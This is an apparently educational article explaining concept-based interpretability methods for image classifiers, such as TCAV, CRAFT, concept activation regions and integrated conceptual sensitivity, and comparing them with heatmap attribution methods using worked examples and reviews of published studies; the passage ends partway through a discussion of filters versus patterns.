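# Concept-based explanations of image classifiers: TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CRAFT compared with feature attribution

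## Two ways to explain an image classifier: heatmaps and concepts

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "chain saw". It learns from labelled photographs by adjusting millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell why it made a prediction just by reading those weights. Researchers have therefore developed methods to explain a trained network's predictions. Feature attribution, the older family of methods, scores each pixel or region of an image by its influence on the output and usually displays the scores as a heatmap. Concept-based methods explain predictions in terms of concepts, which are properties of images that a person can recognise, such as a texture, an object part or a colour.

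*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures how often a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, pushes images of a class, such as zebras, towards that class. ConceptSHAP divides the credit for the network's decisions among a set of concepts. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name that finds concepts without anyone labelling them and marks where each one appears in an image.

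### From pixels to class scores

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, whose simple final layers make the notation easy to follow. Its input $x$ is a list of 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each pixel in a 224 × 224 crop. Each layer transforms the list it receives into a new one, and the numbers it computes for a given input are the network's activations at that layer. The last convolutional stage produces 2,048 feature maps, which are 7 × 7 grids of numbers. Each cell in a grid corresponds roughly to one patch of the image. The network averages each grid to a single number, and a final linear layer turns the resulting 2,048 numbers into 1,000 logits, one score for each ImageNet class. He and colleagues trained the network on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs.

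A logit is the raw score $f_c(x)$ for class $c$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp f_c(x)}{\sum_{c'} \exp f_{c'}(x)}$$

Many explanation methods use the logit rather than the probability, because a class's probability can rise simply because the scores of the other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they generated images that maximise a class's score.

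Concept methods split the network at a layer the analyst chooses, so that $f(x) = h(g(x))$. The first part, $g$, turns the image into activations $a = g(x)$, and the rest, $h$, called the head, turns the activations into class scores. If the cut in ResNet-50 comes after the averaging step, $a$ has 2,048 entries and the head is one linear layer, so $f_c(x) = v_c \cdot a + b_c$, where $v_c$ contains the head's weights for class $c$ and $b_c$ is a constant. If the cut comes just before the averaging, $a$ has 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 entries and the head includes the averaging. Each block of the network ends in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so in both cases $a$ has no negative entries, a property CRAFT relies on.

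### Four ways to compute a heatmap

Simonyan and colleagues started from a case where the answer is obvious. If a logit were just a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but very close to a given image $x_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

$$f_c(x) \approx f_c(x_0) + \nabla f_c(x_0) \cdot (x - x_0)$$

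The gradient $\nabla f_c(x_0)$ supplies the weights. Each pixel has three colour values, so Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest magnitude among the three:

$$M_{ij} = \max_r \left| \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_{ij,r}} \right|$$

Here $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $r$ its colour channel. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. A tiny change to a bright pixel would change the logit a lot.

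A gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to the input, so it can miss what produced the prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore zero, and it attributes none of the rise to $x$, even though $x$ is the only input.

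Their method, Integrated Gradients, accumulates gradients along the way. It starts from a baseline $x'$, for images usually an all-black picture, and moves in a straight line to the actual image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-input example, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the integral is ½. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the entire change. In general, the scores of all the pixels add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, so each pixel's score is its share of the difference between the output for this image and the output for a black one. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, a word that concept methods use for something else. Approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

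The scores depend heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is zero, a pixel value of zero scores zero whatever the pixel depicts, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to inputs with identical roles and identical values. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$. The Shapley method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs from baseline to actual value, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

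Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moves the computation from the pixels to the feature maps of a late layer. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the usual reasons: raw pixel gradients tend to be noisy, and late feature maps carry more information about the class. Let $A_{m,ij}$ be the value of feature map $m$ at cell $(i, j)$, and $Z$ the number of cells. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map to get one weight per map, then takes the weighted sum:

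$$\alpha_m^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_{m,ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m \alpha_m^c A_m\Big)$$

In a bright cell, the active feature maps together raise the logit for class $c$. The ReLU sets cells whose net effect is to lower it to zero. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the image. Grad-CAM pictures look blurry because the original map is coarse, with only 49 cells in ResNet-50's last stage.

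ResNet-50's head only averages and takes a weighted sum, so each $\alpha_m^c$ equals the head's weight divided by 49, and the cells of the map, before the ReLU, add up exactly to the logit minus the constant $b_c$. In networks with more layers after the chosen one, the weights are only a linear approximation. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the "tiger cat" map covers the cat and the "boxer" map covers the dog, while guided backpropagation, a pixel-level method, gives nearly the same picture for both. They also used heatmaps from a network called VGG-16 to draw boxes around objects. For the top prediction, Grad-CAM's boxes had an error rate of 56.5%, against 61.1% for the pixel gradient. This is evidence about how well the heatmaps locate objects, but it is less clear whether it is evidence about the network, since, as Sundararajan and colleagues note,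 an object's surroundings may also contribute to a prediction.

Occlusion needs no gradients at all. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. For a covered region $R$, the score is the drop

$$O_c(R) = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus R})$$

where $x_{\setminus R}$ is the image with $R$ masked. (Zeiler and Fergus tracked the probability; the logit works the same way.) A bright region is one whose removal lowers the score. As *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) notes, the procedure requires no access to the network's structure or weights. It does require a forward pass for every position of the square, and Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM gives very similar maps for a tiny fraction of the computation. A masked photograph is also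 an odd input, and a score may drop partly because the network never met grey squares in training. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this worry about tests that perturb pixels, and it applies here too.

In one of Zeiler and Fergus's examples, the top label changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid a Pomeranian's face but left a ball in view. In another, a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the fifth layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. So a network can represent something strongly while its output depends mostly on something else, a problem that also affects concept methods.

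The four methods measure different things, and two heatmaps of one prediction can disagree without an error in either.

### What a heatmap leaves open

Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged that Grad-CAM's heatmap locates the cat but is too coarse to make clear why the network chose "tiger cat". They multiplied it by a fine-grained gradient map, and the resulting picture highlights stripes, pointed ears and eyes. The picture does not show which of these features led to the label, and higher resolution would not help. A viewer who chooses the stripes is relying on what they already know about tiger cats.

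Fel and colleagues describe this as the difference between "where" and "what". Their example is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 classified as "shovel". An ordinary heatmap marks the influential regions of the photograph but doesn't explain the mistake. CRAFT returned two leading concepts with their locations, which Fel and colleagues name "dirt" and "ski pants". The error seems more reasonable given these concepts, because dirt is common in pictures of shovels and people who clear snow from a driveway often wear ski pants. The training images probably didn't include an astronaut's trousers.

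The explanation is persuasive, but the concept names are human interpretations of the image crops that express each concept most strongly. Another viewer might have written "padded white fabric". A heatmap avoids this problem because it needs no names. The example shows what a concept explanation offers, but we would need a separate test to determine whether the network's output really depended on ski pants.

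Heatmaps are also local explanations, meaning that each one explains a single prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a class or a dataset. Kim and colleagues give the example of heatmaps for two cat photographs, with brighter ears in one of them. To judge how important ears are to the class "cat", someone would have to inspect many maps by eye, and the user can't ask the method about ears specifically. TCAV gives one number for a chosen concept across the whole class. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, also list the missing conceptual level as a weakness of heatmaps, which don't show whether the model detected a bird's beak or just a bright area. Another weakness they list is that some heatmaps hardly change when researchers randomise the network's weights.

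### A direction as a stand-in for a concept

To say that a network responded to stripes, we need something inside the network that represents stripes. TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CRAFT all use a direction in activation space. If the activations $a$ have 2,048 entries, a direction $w$ is a list of 2,048 numbers, and moving along it means raising some activations and lowering others in fixed proportions. A direction that represents one concept is called a concept activation vector, or CAV. Kim and colleagues compare the derivative along a CAV with the pixel gradient. The pixel derivative $\partial f_c / \partial x_{ij}$ measures how the logit responds to a change in one pixel, while $\nabla h_c(a) \cdot w$ measures how it responds when the activations move slightly along $w$. Both are ordinary derivatives, but the second measures sensitivity to a concept with a name, such as stripes.

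A concept bank $W$ is a set of $K$ such directions, $w_1$ to $w_K$. For each input, the concept coefficients $u_1$ to $u_K$ give the strength of each concept in the activations. One can read a coefficient off as the dot product $w_k \cdot a$, or, as CRAFT does, choose all the coefficients together so that the directions rebuild the activations:

$$a \approx u_1 w_1 + u_2 w_2 + \dots + u_K w_K$$

A concept may not correspond to a direction in a network's activations. ResNet-50's head computes $v_c \cdot a + b_c$ for each class $c$, so training forces the last activations $a$ into an arrangement where the direction $v_c$ tracks that class. Nothing forces the same arrangement for stripes or dirt, which are not classes, or in earlier layers.

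For intermediate layers, the case is empirical. Kim and colleagues cite the linear probes of Alain and Bengio (2016), who trained simple linear classifiers on a network's intermediate activations. When such a classifier succeeds, its weights give a direction that separates one group of inputs from another. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network's head uses it.

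*Network Dissection* (2017) tested whether arbitrary directions in activation space match concepts as well as single units do. The method compares the image regions where a unit (here, one feature map) is active with regions that people have labelled, and counts how many distinct concepts the units of a layer match. If most directions matched concepts, a random rotation of the activation space would change which concepts the new axes match but leave the count about the same. In the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, rotation reduced the count by 80%. A longer paper from the same project, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), adds that for most concepts the best single unit was a better match than the best detector found after a random rotation. So although some directions match concepts, an arbitrary one probably will not.

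Results differ on later networks. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the rotation test on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and inside the residual blocks of ResNet-50. In both cases, the share of interpretable units tended to rise as the axes turned away from the network's own units. This favours general directions over single units, but it also means that the right directions depend on the architecture and that one cannot assume in advance where they lie.

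The assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction is fairly well supported for many concepts but unproven for any particular one. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) reviews alternatives that represent a concept as a cluster of activations or through a nonlinear function. These can fit nonlinear patterns, but nonlinear functions are harder to interpret, and vectors remain the standard choice.

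Lee and colleagues also divide the field by where the concepts come from. In TCAV, the user supplies them as sets of example images. Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures from a search engine for some of their experiments. The user can test a specific concept this way, but learns nothing about concepts they didn't think of. CRAFT discovers its concepts by factorizing the activations of image crops. This can reveal something nobody expected, like the ski pants, but a person must still look at each direction and name it, and some directions may have no sensible name.

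All of these methods explain a network that has already been trained. Concept bottleneck models, which Nguyen and colleagues trace to Koh and colleagues, are instead built to first predict values for a list of human-defined concepts and then predict the class from those values. They usually require concept labels across the training set and are sometimes less accurate. Lee and colleagues add that the concept values can "leak" other information about the image.

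## Testing a concept the user chooses: the 2018 method of Kim and colleagues

TCAV, which Kim and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018, measures the influence of a concept such as stripes on a network that recognises zebras. The network does not need an output for stripes or training photographs labelled with them. The method needs some example images and access to the network's gradients, and it leaves the network's weights unchanged.

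### Learning a direction from examples

The user first collects images that show the concept. These images can come from any source, because the concept doesn't have to be one of the network's classes or a label in its training data. *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for Captum, a software library that implements the method, uses 120 pictures each of striped, zigzagged and dotted textures. The user also collects random images for contrast.

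The network computes the activations $a = g(x)$ of every image at the chosen layer. For a convolutional layer, Kim and colleagues flatten the feature maps into one long list, so each position in each map has its own entry. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Training chooses a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that, with as few errors as possible,

$$w \cdot a + b > 0 \ \text{ for concept images}, \qquad w \cdot a + b < 0 \ \text{ for random images}$$

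The points where $w \cdot a + b = 0$ form the classifier's boundary. With two activations the boundary is a line, and with 2,048 it is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a line in that many dimensions. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the concept images. The CAV is $w$ scaled to length 1.

An even simpler way to get a direction is to subtract the average activations of the random images from those of the concept images. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that this gave the most stable CAVs for a given amount of computing time.

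Kim and colleagues checked by eye whether their CAVs matched the intended concepts. They sorted pictures of stripes by how closely their activations aligned with a CAV for "CEO", and the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because chief executives wear suits. They also generated images that strongly activate a CAV, and those for "knitted texture" and "corgi" roughly resembled the concepts. These checks are informal, but the pinstripes illustrate that a CAV represents whatever distinguishes the example images from the random ones, which can include clothing.

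### A derivative along a concept

The derivative in TCAV works like a pixel gradient, except that the step goes along the CAV at the chosen layer. For class $c$ and concept $k$, the sensitivity of an image $x$ is the directional derivative

$$S_{c,k}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h_c(g(x) + \varepsilon w_k) - h_c(g(x))}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h_c(g(x)) \cdot w_k$$

The result is a single number for the whole image, and the user decided what it refers to when choosing the examples.

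To describe a whole class, Kim and colleagues take a set $X_c$ of images with that label and count how many have a positive sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{c,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : S_{c,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_c|}$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations, the CAV for stripes is (0.6, 0.8), and the class set consists of four zebra photographs.

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity | Positive? |
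|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 | yes |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 | yes |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2 | no |
| D | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7 | yes |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Photographs A and B add equally to the score, although the logit rises ten times as fast in A. The score would still be 0.75 if A's sensitivity fell from 2.0 to 0.01, but it would rise to 1 if C's went from −0.2 to 0.01. A score of 0.75 therefore means that stripes raise the "zebra" logit for three quarters of these images, by an unknown amount.

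Kim and colleagues noted that one could use the magnitudes of the derivatives instead, and Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability* offers both versions. The count has the advantage of a fixed scale from 0 to 1, while the magnitude of a derivative depends on the network and the layer.

If a network like ResNet-50 is cut after its final averaging step, the remaining head is linear, so the gradient of the logit is the same vector $v_c$ for every image. Every image then has the same sensitivity, $v_c \cdot w_k$, and a single CAV gives a score of 1 if this product is positive and 0 otherwise. Scores in between come from nonlinear heads or from averaging over several CAVs.

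### Is the direction meaningful?

A classifier trained to separate two random piles of photographs also has a boundary, so even a meaningless "concept" yields a CAV and a score. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues retrain the classifier many times, typically 500, against different random images. Each run gives one TCAV score. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average differs from 0.5, the value for a concept with no consistent effect:

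$$t = \frac{\overline{\mathrm{TCAV}} - 0.5}{s / \sqrt{R}}$$

Here $R$ is the number of runs and $s$ is the standard deviation of their scores. Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They divide by two, so the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. They discard concepts that fail the test, such as "dotted", which had a high score for zebras in one layer of GoogLeNet.

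The test can establish that an effect is consistent, but the effect may still be tiny. If each run in a layer gives either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and with 500 runs an average just above 0.55 is enough to pass. Dividing the significance threshold by two is also a weak correction for someone who tests many concepts in many layers. Retraining against new random images cannot reveal that the concept images were badly chosen, because the concept images stay the same.

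The released software also uses a different test from the published one. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, report that the code compares a concept's scores with those of CAVs trained on random images rather than with a fixed 0.5. The two tests should mostly agree over many runs, because a random CAV is as likely to point one way as the other. They may disagree over few runs, and the example in Kim and colleagues' released code uses two random experiments.

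Wenkmann and Garreau show that using more random images per run stabilizes the CAV but often not the TCAV score. They prove, under mild conditions, that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images, and they confirmed this on ResNet-50 with striped, zigzagged and dotted textures. The variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then often levelled off. They attribute this to images whose sensitivity is at or near zero, where a tiny error in the CAV flips its sign. They recommend dividing a fixed set of random images among many runs of modest size and averaging the scores.

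Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, agree about the cause but dispute the remedy. Dividing the stock makes each CAV noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. They would train one CAV on everything and replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth one:

$$\frac{1}{|X_c|} \sum_{x \in X_c} \Phi\!\left(\frac{S_{c,k}(x)}{\tau(x)}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\tau(x)$ is the standard deviation of the image's sensitivity across random choices of examples. If $\tau$ were 0.5 for all four zebra photographs, A would count as 1.00, B as 0.66, C as 0.34 and D as 0.92, and the score would be 0.73. Under a normal model of the errors, each term is the probability that the concept's true effect on that image is positive. Schnoor and colleagues also prove, under this model, that a flatter curve reproduces the average of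 many runs without increasing the variance.

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because Wenkmann and Garreau's advice assumes the original count and Schnoor and colleagues replace it. The smooth version adds a way to express doubt about the sign of an effect, but like the original count, it doesn't measure the effect's size. As the number of examples grows, $\tau$ shrinks, and photograph B's 0.2 again counts almost as much as A's 2.0.

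### Comparing related concepts

CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions because both sets of examples contain hair and the random images mostly don't. Kim and colleagues therefore introduced relative CAVs, which use a classifier trained to separate one concept from another instead of from random images. Hair then no longer helps the classifier tell the two sets apart, and the resulting direction runs from black hair to brown hair. With several concepts, the contrast set for each one combines examples of the others, so the set for stripes contains dotted and meshed textures.

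A score from a relative CAV can rank concepts, but a high score is weak evidence that the concept matters much to the class. With two concepts, swapping them reverses the CAV and the sign of every sensitivity, so the two scores add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. If "brown rather than black" scores 0.8, "black rather than brown" scores 0.2, even if hair colour hardly affects the class.

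### What Kim and colleagues found

Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs for many of their experiments on GoogLeNet and Inception-v3, two widely used image classifiers. Some results matched common sense. Red was important for fire engines, Siberian huskies were important for dogsleds, and "striped" was consistently the most important texture for zebras among the CAVs that passed the significance test.

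With just 30 search-engine pictures per concept, "arms" scored as more important to the dumbbell class than the other concepts tested. Other researchers had earlier generated an image that strongly activated a dumbbell neuron, and it showed an arm holding the dumbbell. TCAV quantified this association. Arms probably appear in many of the training photographs of dumbbells, although the score can't show where the association came from.

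Kim and colleagues also found that "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and that a concept for one race was relevant to "ping-pong ball". The networks' labels included neither gender nor race. These findings show how a user can collect images to test a suspicion about bias. They don't establish that the network would recognise an apron less often on a man, because testing that would require photographs of men in aprons. A "female" CAV may also reflect differences in hair or clothing between the example sets, just as the "CEO" CAV reflected pinstripes.

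Kim and colleagues used the accuracy of the linear classifiers to estimate roughly where in the network each concept becomes available. On held-out images, classifiers for colours were accurate at every layer, while those for people and objects became more accurate in later layers. This fits the usual account of convolutional networks, in which early layers respond to edges and later layers combine them into objects. As with any linear probe, high accuracy doesn't show that the head uses the concept. The TCAV scores are more relevant to whether it does. The effect of race on "ping-pong ball" grew towards the output, while textures such as stripes already affected "zebra" in earlier layers.

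Kim and colleagues ran two further checks on TCAV scores. In networks trained on images with printed captions, the scores for image and caption closely followed an approximate ground truth. In the second check, they slightly altered a noise image and an unrelated photograph so that the network classified both as zebras. The distributions of TCAV scores for these images differed from those for real zebras. This suggests that an unusual distribution might reveal such attacks, though Kim and colleagues did not claim to have a defence.

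Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe). Doctors look for particular signs at each grade, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) or scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, TCAV scores were high for the relevant signs and low for an irrelevant one.

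At grade 1, the model's scores did not fully match the judgement of the medical expert who reviewed the results. Microaneurysms scored high, as they should, but so did HMA, a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and the expert said she would like to tell it to give HMA less importance at grade 1.

This is a good example of an explanation that a specialist can dispute, but it does not fully diagnose the error. The score means that moving towards HMA raises the logit for grade 1, which alone would make a grade 1 prediction more likely. HMA would cause mild cases to be graded as moderate only if it raised the grade 2 logit even more. One could test this by taking the derivative of the difference between the two logits. Kim and colleagues reported neither this test nor a retrained model in which HMA counted for less.

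Later methods borrowed from this work the ideas of representing concepts as directions, scoring a whole class, explaining networks already in use, and filtering out meaningless directions with a statistical test. However, Kim and colleagues left the automatic discovery of concepts to future work, and high scores don't show that the tested concepts are sufficient to explain the network's predictions. "Striped" and "horse" might both score 1 for zebras even if the network also relies on dry grass, which nobody tested.

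### Concepts that do not fit one direction

A CAV requires a flat boundary between images with a concept and images without it. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) argue that a trained network may not have one, even when it separates its classes perfectly. They consider four classes: tigers and zebras, which have stripes, and lions and cows, which do not.

Suppose that each class occupies one corner of a square in a layer with two activations: zebras at (1, 1), tigers at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can cut off any corner, so a linear head can recognise every class. But no line separates the striped animals from the others. A linear function that is positive for zebras and tigers must be positive at their midpoint, (0, 0), which is also the midpoint of lions and cows, so the function can't be negative for both of them. Subtracting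 one group's average from the other's also fails, because the difference is zero.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the line with a region, which they call a concept activation region, or CAR. They start from a kernel $\kappa(a, a')$, a function that is large when two sets of activations are close together. With $n$ positive examples $a_i^+$ and $n$ negative examples $a_i^-$, the concept density at a point $a$ is

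$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(a, a_i^+) - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(a, a_i^-)$$

The density is positive near examples with the concept and negative near examples without it. In the square, it is positive around both the zebra and the tiger corners. Computing the density requires a comparison with every example, so Crabbé and van der Schaar define the region with a support vector classifier, which draws a curved boundary using only some of the examples. Their class-wide score, TCAR, is the share of a class's images that fall inside the region.

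They compared the two approaches on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of 200 bird species. The curved classifiers were substantially more accurate on held-out examples, especially in the last layers. Early layers often have far more activations than there are examples, which makes it easier for a flat boundary to separate the examples. In some earlier layers of the bird network, neither type of classifier generalised well.

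Crabbé and van der Schaar then compared the class-wide scores with human annotations of how many examples in each class show the concept. The correlations were 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV on digits, 0.99 and 0.74 on heartbeats, and 0.86 and 0.52 on birds. For example, TCAV wrongly associated American crows with yellow wings.

The design of this comparison favours TCAR, because TCAR counts how many images of a class contain the concept according to the activations and so should agree with annotations that count the same thing. TCAV measures how the logit responds to a change, whereas TCAR's formula contains neither a gradient nor the head $h$. If a network encoded wing colour but its head ignored it, TCAR could still be 1. The crow result suggests that something was wrong with TCAV's direction or its sign count, but a high TCAR score isn't evidence that the network used the concept for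 its prediction. The classifiers' higher accuracy is the stronger result, since it shows that some concepts occupy regions that one direction describes poorly.

### Integrated Gradients along a CAV

Schrouff and colleagues kept the direction and changed the derivative. A directional derivative, like a pixel gradient, is small wherever the output has levelled off. They therefore accumulate the derivative from a baseline $a'$, such as the activations for a black image, to the actual activations $a$:

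$$\mathrm{ICS}_{c,k}(x) = \big((a - a') \cdot w_k\big) \int_0^1 \nabla h_c\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big) \cdot w_k \, d\alpha$$

The name is short for Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity. Schrouff and colleagues use the predicted probability as the output $h_c$. The term before the integral is the distance travelled in the concept's direction, and the integral is the average slope along the path. Averaging over a class gives a global score that depends on magnitude as well as sign.

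One choice of baseline makes the formula especially simple. If $a' = a - \lambda w_k$, the path runs exactly along the CAV, and

$$\mathrm{ICS}_{c,k}(x) = h_c(a) - h_c(a - \lambda w_k)$$

This method applies occlusion to a concept by subtracting some of the concept from the activations and recording how much the output drops. If the amount subtracted, $\lambda$, is very small, every score is close to zero, and if it is very large, almost any direction can appear relevant. The scores also depend on the choice of baseline, as they do when occluding pixels, and the scores of several concepts need not add up to the change in the output.

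Schrouff and colleagues tested the method on images of red or green bars, either horizontal or vertical. They trained a small network to recognise the orientation, which was independent of colour. It reached 100% accuracy on test images. The network's activations nevertheless encoded colour, and TCAV gave colour a significant score in two of three layers. ICS stayed close to zero for colour and was about 50% for the orientation of vertical bars. Larger networks trained on objects pasted onto unrelated scenes gave similar results. For irrelevant concepts, TCAV scores were typically near 0 or 1 instead of 0.5. A tiny but consistent slope can produce such scores, as in the last-layer case above.

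TCAV and ICS also differ on ordinary photographs. For the class "basketball", TCAV gave the ball, hoop, floor and jersey a score of 1 each, gender 0.85 and race 0.91. ICS ranked the ball highest and the hoop next, while its scores for gender and race were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the network is unbiased. It does weaken conclusions about bias that rest only on a high sign count, including the one about aprons. With small example sets, ICS values could fall below 0.1% in wide layers, and the researchers had to enlarge the sets with flipped and recoloured copies.

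Because ICS scores individual images, Schrouff and colleagues could also test whether it helps people predict a network's answer for a particular image. They asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would answer "zebra" for 40 images. Participants without explanations were right 69% of the time, those with class-wide scores 65%, and those with both class-wide and per-image scores 82%. Many of the images were borderline cases, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey, so the task may have suited per-image explanations. Some participants wondered whether the concepts covered everything that mattered, and whether scores near zero for all of them meant that the network would not answer "zebra".

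## How a direction learned from examples can mislead

A person could spot the pinstripes behind the "CEO" CAV by looking at a few pictures. Other faults are harder to see, because a faulty CAV can still classify new examples accurately and pass the significance test.

### The same concept from different photographs

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much a CAV depends on the dataset its examples come from. They used a ResNet-18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene and took concept examples from two labelled photograph datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. For each of 32 concepts, they trained one CAV on each dataset and compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

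The average cosine similarity between two CAVs for the same concept was under 0.1. For "ceiling" it was 0.27, and for "rock" it was slightly negative. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions also have a cosine near 0, so the two CAVs were nearly unrelated. Both still detected the concept well. Given one image with the concept and one without, they ranked the image with the concept higher about nine times in ten.

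Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is what the collections contain. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. A low cosine doesn't prove that the TCAV scores differ, since a score depends only on how the CAV lines up with the gradients. But two other methods gave visibly different explanations depending on the collection. A simple model that predicts the network's answer from concept labels explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when fitted on ADE20k, and by plaything and road when fitted on Pascal. Network Dissection gave very different labels to 60 of 123 units.

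They advise choosing example images that resemble the network's training data, but admit that this is difficult because few large image collections have concept labels.

Wenkmann and Garreau proved that a CAV approaches a limiting direction as random images are added. That direction depends on the concept images the user chose, so more random images won't fix a problem that comes from the concept images.

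### Hard concepts and long lists

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network can recognise beds. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared how well classifiers learn concepts and classes, using average precision adjusted for how common each one is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in a widely used collection and 37.5% for the scene classes they are meant to explain. The gap was wider for birds, with 2.3% for their attributes and 65.9% for the species. They also examined a method that splits a prediction into contributions from concept vectors, and found that it explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which are harder to learn than "bathroom" itself.

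They conclude that explanations should only use concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This seems too strict. The class scores came from a network trained on those classes, while the concept scores came from linear classifiers added to a network trained for a different task (although features from a scene network gave similar results). A low score shows that a concept is hard for a linear classifier to detect, but the network could still make some use of an unreliable bathtub detector. The narrower practical lesson for TCAV is that a score means little if the CAV behind it can't detect its own concept.

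Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 participants online. Some were given explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and the others were given ten example images per class for comparison. Participants in the concept groups marked which concepts they saw in a picture, and their marks determined which of four classes the explanation favoured.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct class |
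|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | n/a | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

With longer lists, people took more time and missed more of the concepts, but chose the right class about as often. Ramaswamy and colleagues put the upper limit at 32 concepts. That figure rests largely on participants' preferences. When offered explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The limit matters a lot for concept banks, but little to someone testing three textures with TCAV.

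### Filters and patterns

A linear classifier's weights are chosen to separate two groups, and the direction that best separates them may differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) calls the separating direction a filter and the concept's direction a pattern.

A layer might have two activations. Stripes raise the first by 1 and don't change the second, so the pattern is (1, 0). Brightness varies randomly between images, independently of stripes, and adds the same amount to both activations. Someone who looked only at the first activation would often mistake a bright plain image for a striped one. Subtracting most of the second activation from the first works better, because the second contains the brightness without the stripes.

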